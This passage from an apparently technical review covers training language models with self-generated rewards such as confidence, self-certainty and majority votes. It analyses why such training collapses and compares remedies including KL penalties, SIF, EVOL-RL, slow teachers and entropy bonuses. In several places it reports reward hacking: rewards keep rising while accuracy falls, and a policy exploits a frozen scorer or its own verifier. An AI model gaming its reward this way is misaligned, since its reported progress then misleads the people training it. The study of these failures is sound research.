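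GX-Chen and colleagues tested their argument by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. With ordinary training, all but one of the plotted runs ended up giving only one number, usually the one the starting model preferred. Changing the reward to cancel the starting model's preference kept more variety with both forward and reverse KL.

But the runs collapsed further than the theory predicts. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the theory can't explain why some runs settled on the less common number. Later updates probably amplified chance differences between small groups. The experiment supports the practical warning about both penalties better than it supports the formula.

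The abstract of the later conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is more careful about the direction of the KL penalty, stating that the type of penalty helps determine the optimum, along with the reward, the reference model and β. That fits the calculation above, where changing the direction changed the size of the smaller peak but not which peak was larger.

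### A reward that grows as the policy sharpens

A confidence reward is harder for the KL penalty to counteract because the reward gap can widen during training. When the reward is the log-probability of the whole output, its average is the negative of the policy's entropy, while the backward penalty adds β times that entropy to the objective. The optimum therefore keeps more than one output only if β is greater than one, as in the earlier analysis.

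With a forward penalty and two equally probable methods, the smaller peak's share ε at the optimum solves

log( (1 − ε) / ε ) = β (1 − 2ε) / ( 2ε (1 − ε) ).

| β | Smaller peak, backward penalty | Smaller peak, forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 31% |
| Above 1 | 50% | 50% |

Both penalties keep the peaks equal only when β is at least one. Below that, the second peak shrinks gradually under the forward penalty and disappears under the backward penalty. At β = 0.005, the forward penalty preserves only about an eighth as much of the second peak as it would with a fixed reward gap of one, because the gap in log-probability has grown to about 8.

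The objection applies even more strongly to this confidence reward than to a fixed one. At the usual values of β, a KL penalty in either direction leaves one dominant peak, although a forward penalty would leave a little more to recover. This result doesn't hold exactly for self-certainty or token entropy, which can rank outputs differently from log-probability.

### Penalty strength in practice

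Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor at four penalty strengths. The table gives accuracy on mathematics (GSM8K and MATH500) and code (LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval-O).

| β | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| 0 | 80.9% | 59.8% | 8.1% | 39.0% |
| 0.0001 | 79.3% | 61.6% | 9.0% | 36.4% |
| 0.005 | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |
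| 0.01 | 80.3% | 61.8% | 13.0% | 39.4% |

The penalty made little difference in mathematics, and the model didn't collapse even without it. But Intuitor's gain on LiveCodeBench disappeared at the two lowest penalty settings. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty is a critical safeguard when training has no outside feedback. The results support this for tasks outside the training data, at least over a short run. They don't show which penalty value is best, because the scores at 0.005 and 0.01 are close and the paper reports only one result for each.

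He and colleagues tested the penalty in longer runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, comparing β = 0.005 with no penalty. Under majority voting, the penalty brought small early gains, made training more erratic and delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. It made little difference with the other rewards. Models trained with the two entropy-based rewards answered correctly slightly more often but still collapsed. Only the self-certainty run avoided collapse, and the penalty may not be the reason, because the self-certainty run in the group's main comparison had also declined slowly without collapsing.

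He et al. argue that training is erratic because the reward sharpens the policy while the penalty pulls it back. They add that penalties designed for fixed rewards can't stabilize training when the reward changes with the policy. This is plausible for confidence scores but less so for majority voting, where the reward gap between agreeing and disagreeing answers is always one. A simpler explanation for both is that a β of 0.005 is much too small. If the majority answer stays fixed, the optimal policy at that β multiplies the answer's odds by e²⁰⁰, and GRPO weakens the penalty further by dividing the reward by its spread within the group.

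Much stronger penalties can limit learning. With correctness rewards, Li and colleagues found that the model learned less with a backward penalty above 0.02 than with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty. With a confidence reward, Zhao and colleagues tested penalties only up to 0.01, so their results, like He and colleagues', don't show what happens near the theoretical threshold of one.

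## Ways to delay or prevent collapse

A model trained on its own confidence determines its own reward, so it can reinforce a mistake without being corrected. Training for less time, using confidence differently or rewarding variety can delay the effects considerably, but the problem remains unless the reward uses evidence from outside the model.

### Training on fewer problems

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority votes on random subsets of DAPO-17k. Every run made 600 updates with 32 problems each, so each problem came up more often in smaller subsets.

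| Problems in the set | Passes through the set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | About 38 | Collapsed |
| 2,048 | About 9 | Collapsed |
| 8,192 | About 2 | Collapsed |
| 16,384 | About 1 | Collapsed |

They repeated the three smallest settings with three random seeds. The runs with 32 problems never collapsed and those with 512 always did.

Their explanation is that a model can memorize answers to a few problems through small, local changes, while a large set forces it to change its general behaviour. As evidence, they measured KL(policy || starting model) during training. It reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. (These must be averages per token. Raising one answer's share from 50% to nearly 100% takes a divergence of at least 0.69 over whole responses.)

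A twofold difference is small if it is supposed to explain why some runs stay stable and others collapse. The measurement also covers only each run's own training problems, so it can't be used to test the explanation that the policy changed less on other problems.

A simpler explanation is that a majority vote produces no update once all the sampled answers to a problem agree, and the model reached agreement quickly on the set of 32 problems. In a larger set, many problems stay undecided for longer and continue to change the parameters they share. Ding's model of collapse makes a similar prediction, because with fewer problems, each one settles before a shared drift can grow. If this is right, small sets may protect less well against collapse when the reward is self-certainty or token entropy, because sampled answers rarely get equal scores on those measures. The dataset-size experiment used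 only majority votes.

Small datasets suit test-time training. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose on both AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 and then levelled off. When they trained on all of DAPO-17k with the same batch size, accuracy rose and then fell, as usual.

A run on 32 problems with wrong majority answers improved scores on other benchmarks, but the majority answers to those 32 problems stayed wrong. Training on a small set therefore confines the damage to the training problems, though in test-time training those are the problems the user wants solved.

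Stopping early works for a similar reason. In another comparison by He and colleagues, one pass through 40,000 or 56,000 problems led to clear reward hacking, while one pass through 8,000 or 17,000 had not yet done so. At their usual 64 problems per update, the longer runs make roughly 600 to 900 updates and the shorter ones fewer than 300. The reward keeps rising after accuracy falls, so deciding when to stop requires some labelled problems or another warning sign.

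Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 also delayed collapse under majority voting, sequence probability and both entropy-based rewards, although it lowered the best accuracy under majority voting. With self-certainty, the higher temperature kept the policy from stabilizing and made accuracy worse.

### Voting over certainty profiles

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* keeps self-certainty but changes how it turns into a reward. Its method, SIF, works as follows:

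1. The policy writes eight responses to a problem. SIF leaves out any response shorter than 550 tokens.
2. It sorts the tokens of each remaining response from highest to lowest self-certainty. It then averages the scores in ten windows of 100 tokens, spaced evenly from the top of this ranking to the bottom.
3. It compares the responses in pairs. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
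4. A response earns a reward of one if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and zero if it doesn't.
5. GRPO updates the policy using these rewards. SIF skips any group in which all the rewards are equal.

Suppose one response averages 60 in its two most certain windows and 20 in the other eight, while another averages 25 throughout. Intuitor would rank the first higher because its overall mean is 28, against 25 for the second. SIF ranks the second higher because it has the larger value in eight of the ten windows, so a few extreme tokens can no longer decide the comparison.

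The table gives average accuracy over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks after training on MATH. The SIF result is from the final checkpoint, while the result for each of the other trained models is from the checkpoint that scored best on validation problems.

| Model | Before | Intuitor | TTRL | SIF | GRPO, true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
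| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

SIF beat Intuitor on all three models even with this handicap. It also beat training with true answers on both Qwen models, but that probably has more to do with how GRPO was run than with self-certainty. All the methods shared one set of training settings, which may have suited GRPO badly.

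SIF did not narrow the models in test-time training either. After 80 updates, pass@8 had risen on all seven benchmarks for both models tested, by an average of 4.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 3.9 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

Two of the paper's experiments suggest that SIF's stability comes from its windows and minimum length, although the shorter experiment ended too early to show their benefit. It tested a variant that drops both and rewards a response if its mean self-certainty exceeds that of three quarters of the others, which with eight responses always selects the top two. After 40 updates of test-time training, the variant averaged 46.8% on five benchmarks, compared with 47.2% for full SIF and 42.7% for Intuitor. A separate run on MATH used the same top-two rule for 115 updates, and its accuracy peaked at 75.9% before falling to 6.1%.

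The protection must therefore come from the windows, the minimum length or both. In one comparison, adding only the 550-token minimum to Intuitor raised its final accuracy from 62.7% to 65.2%, while SIF reached 72.7%. Discarding responses at random did not prevent collapse.

SIF still rewards certainty, because a response that is more certain in every window wins every comparison. It would therefore not stop a policy from becoming uniformly more confident in a wrong answer. Accuracy on SIF's training batches fell from 75.2% midway through training to 71.1% at the end, while Intuitor's fell from 68.6% to 24.6%. The runs lasted only 115 updates on models of up to 3 billion parameters, and the paper does not guarantee stability beyond that.

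### Rewarding novel reasoning

Zhou and colleagues keep the majority vote but use novelty to rank the responses on each side of it. Their method, EVOL-RL, converts each response's reasoning into a vector and measures how similar the vectors are. A response's novelty is

u = 1 − (s + m) / 2,

where s is its average similarity to responses on the same side of the vote and m is its similarity to the closest response in the whole group. The method rescales novelty to run from zero to one on each side. Majority responses then earn between 0.5 and 1, and minority responses between −1 and −0.5. Responses without a readable answer earn −1.

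Suppose six of eight responses agree and receive rewards spaced evenly from 0.5 to 1, while the other two receive −1 and −0.5. The majority's advantages range from +0.18 to +0.92, and the two dissenters get −2.03 and −1.29. An ordinary vote would give each majority response +0.58 and each dissenter −1.73. Novelty reduces the penalty for an unusual dissenting answer, but it can't raise that answer's score above the majority's, even if it is the only correct one.

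EVOL-RL makes a larger difference when all eight responses agree. An ordinary vote then produces no update, but EVOL-RL still pushes the policy toward less common reasoning. The policy therefore keeps using several methods, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

EVOL-RL also includes an entropy bonus and a higher upper clipping limit. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on MATH500, including versions of EVOL-RL with parts removed.

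| Training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 32.4% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| TTRL | 10.0% | 28.0% | 7.2% | 29.9% |
| EVOL-RL | 19.0% | 43.2% | 16.1% | 41.9% |
| Without novelty | 12.1% | 27.0% | 11.1% | 34.8% |
| Without the entropy bonus | 18.3% | 38.5% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| Without the higher clipping limit | 12.2% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 31.3% |
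| Without the bonus or the higher limit | 12.8% | 38.8% | 12.5% | 37.4% |

Full EVOL-RL improved all four scores, and removing novelty lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 by 16 points. When the training set was the 30 AIME 2024 problems instead, the entropy bonus and clipping mattered more than novelty on most measures. Oddly, with MATH500 training, removing both the entropy bonus and the clipping change left pass@16 higher than removing the clipping change alone. With so few AIME questions, some of these differences may be noise.

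Under EVOL-RL, entropy and response length fell at first, as they did under TTRL, but later recovered, as did accuracy on AIME 2025. Zhou and colleagues also prove that a small reward for variety spreads probability over every correct method without favouring wrong answers, but the proof assumes that the trainer knows which answers are correct. If the trainer relies on a majority vote instead, the same argument implies that the reward spreads probability over different ways of reaching the majority answer. Rewarding novelty reduces the loss of alternatives that makes collapse hard to reverse, but it does not remove the source of the errors.

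### Rephrased questions and a slower teacher

A model may settle on an answer because of how the question happens to be worded. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to catch this by having a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrase each training question. The model being trained answers each version eight times. The majority answer to the rephrased question then serves as the label for the original, and vice versa.

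A second version of the method takes its labels from a teacher model instead of the current policy. The teacher's majority answer becomes the label, and after each update the teacher's parameters move a small step toward the policy's. The steps shrink from about 1% of the distance to almost nothing by the end of training. A third version combines the slow teacher with rephrasing.

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

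| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 26.2% | 21.1% |
| Self-certainty | 68.4% | 44.8% | 35.4% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% | 40.8% |
| Rephrased questions | 73.8% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Slow teacher | 77.8% | 91.9% | 48.5% |
| Both | 79.2% | 90.5% | 49.0% |
| True answers | 83.6% | 85.1% | 52.9% |

Rephrasing alone kept training stable on MATH but not on the DAPO problems, where the policy still collapsed. One would expect this collapse if the policy makes the same mistake in both wordings. Much of the benefit of rephrasing may come from having twice as many questions. On Qwen3-8B-Base trained on MATH, ordinary majority voting over the original and rephrased questions reached 80.2% on MATH500 and 93.5% on GSM8K, compared with 81.2% and 93.7% when each version supplied the other's labels.

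The slow teacher stayed stable on both datasets, but it only delays the feedback. After 300 updates on the published schedule, the starting model would still have about 23% of the weight in the teacher's parameters, and the rest would come from the policy. Freezing the teacher would break the feedback loop, but the policy could learn only the starting model's majority answers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the DAPO problems, a frozen teacher lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's score from 80.6% to 78.0% on MATH500 and from 94.0% to 88.4% on GSM8K.

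A frozen teacher is probably safer than the frozen scorer that Intuitor's policy learned to exploit, because the policy can't change which answer is most common among the teacher's samples.

In *Co-RL*, Yang and colleagues use two different models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to label each other's training problems. At the end of training, each model scored about 22 points higher on MATH500 than it did under TTRL, and the labels stayed accurate throughout. Each model gets some outside evidence, since the other may make different mistakes. But nothing corrects the mistakes they share, and training on each other's answers could lead them to share more.

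### Entropy bonuses and clipping

An entropy bonus adds λ times the policy's entropy to the objective. With a confidence reward, the objective then rewards both certainty and uncertainty.

The conflict is easiest to calculate when the reward is the log-probability of the whole output. Its average is −H, where H is the entropy over outputs, so adding the bonus and a KL penalty of strength β gives the objective

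(λ + β − 1) H + β E[ log π_ref(y) ].

If the first coefficient, λ + β − 1, is positive, the optimum is the starting distribution raised to the power β / (λ + β − 1) and rescaled to sum to 1. If it is zero or negative, the optimum is a single output. The table uses Intuitor's β of 0.005.

| Entropy bonus λ | Power | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 or less | No limit | One output |
| 0.9975 | 2 | Sharpened |
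| 1 | 1 | Same as the starting model |
| 1.005 | 0.5 | Flattened |
| 1.1 | 0.05 | Close to random text |

Only a bonus between 0.995 and 1 sharpens the policy without collapsing it. At exactly 1, the two terms cancel and the model learns nothing. GRPO rescales its rewards, so real training won't have these exact thresholds, but the terms are still hard to balance. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that ordinary GRPO led to entropy collapse, while maximizing entropy directly caused an "entropy explosion" that destabilized the policy.

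A majority-vote reward is easier to combine with an entropy bonus because the majority answer always earns one more than any other answer, however certain the policy becomes. At the optimum, the reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/(β + λ)), while the bonus also flattens the starting distribution. A larger bonus therefore gradually weakens the push toward the majority answer, which may be why the bonus works in EVOL-RL. However, the bonus rewards variation between synonyms as readily as variation between methods.

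More selective entropy control could help. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch* (Jang, Lee and Kim, 2026) traces collapse to a small set of tokens. Controlling entropy at just those tokens improved mathematical reasoning with both verified and internal rewards.

Asymmetric clipping changes the update rather than the objective. With the usual symmetric limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before clipping stops its contribution, whereas a token at 0.9 can rise to one. Raising the upper limit to 40% lets the rare token reach 0.014, so rare choices with a positive advantage can gain probability faster. But under a confidence reward, the advantage may be wrong, and clipping cannot correct it.

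Preserving variety seems to keep training stable for longer when the reward depends on correct answers. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2026) filters out extremely improbable tokens as noise and protects other rare tokens from suppression. With an outside check on the answers, this method kept training stable for over 3,000 steps, while the most stable majority-vote run by He and colleagues collapsed at around 1,000. The models and settings differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

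### Evidence from outside the model

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. He and colleagues tested whether a model can use this difference to supervise itself on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The player has to search for such an expression but can check one with arithmetic alone.

In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on 4,000 puzzles. The model wrote an expression and then judged, under a separate prompt, whether it was valid, and this verdict was the reward. Both models reached much higher accuracy on 1,000 other puzzles than they did when the reward was average log-probability.

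The accuracy of the verdicts fell around step 200, which the researchers attribute to the policy exploiting the verifier. It then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of correct expressions kept rising. That rise is better evidence that the reward was useful than the recovery is, because better solutions alone can make the verdicts more accurate. For example, if 80% of the expressions are correct, a verifier that always answers "True" is right 80% of the time.

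Success also depended on the prompt. One version listed four checks, and the other added stricter instructions, such as not to look for a new expression and to reject a missing one immediately. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned only with the stricter version, while the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from above 60% to above 80% with both.

He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward and argue that such rewards don't degrade as the model improves. That is true when a program does the arithmetic, but in the main experiment the reward came from the model's own verdicts, which could be wrong. The program only measured how accurate those verdicts were and supplied the reward for a comparison run. The model's judgement may be more reliable than token probabilities on a task that is easy to check, but it is still evidence from inside the model.

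An independent check removes the feedback loop, because the policy can't change the verdict by becoming more confident. Examples include running a program against tests, checking a proof in a formal language, and testing a proposed integral numerically. RLCR gets the same independence by using known correct answers. All of these methods need a task with a reliable check, a requirement that confidence rewards were supposed to avoid.

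A model can lose variety even when its rewards are correct, so the remedies for lost variety are still useful. When Zhou and colleagues added novelty, the entropy bonus and the higher clipping limit to GRPO with true answers, pass@16 rose by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 on AIME 2025, and pass@1 rose by 8.5 and 7.1 points, respectively.
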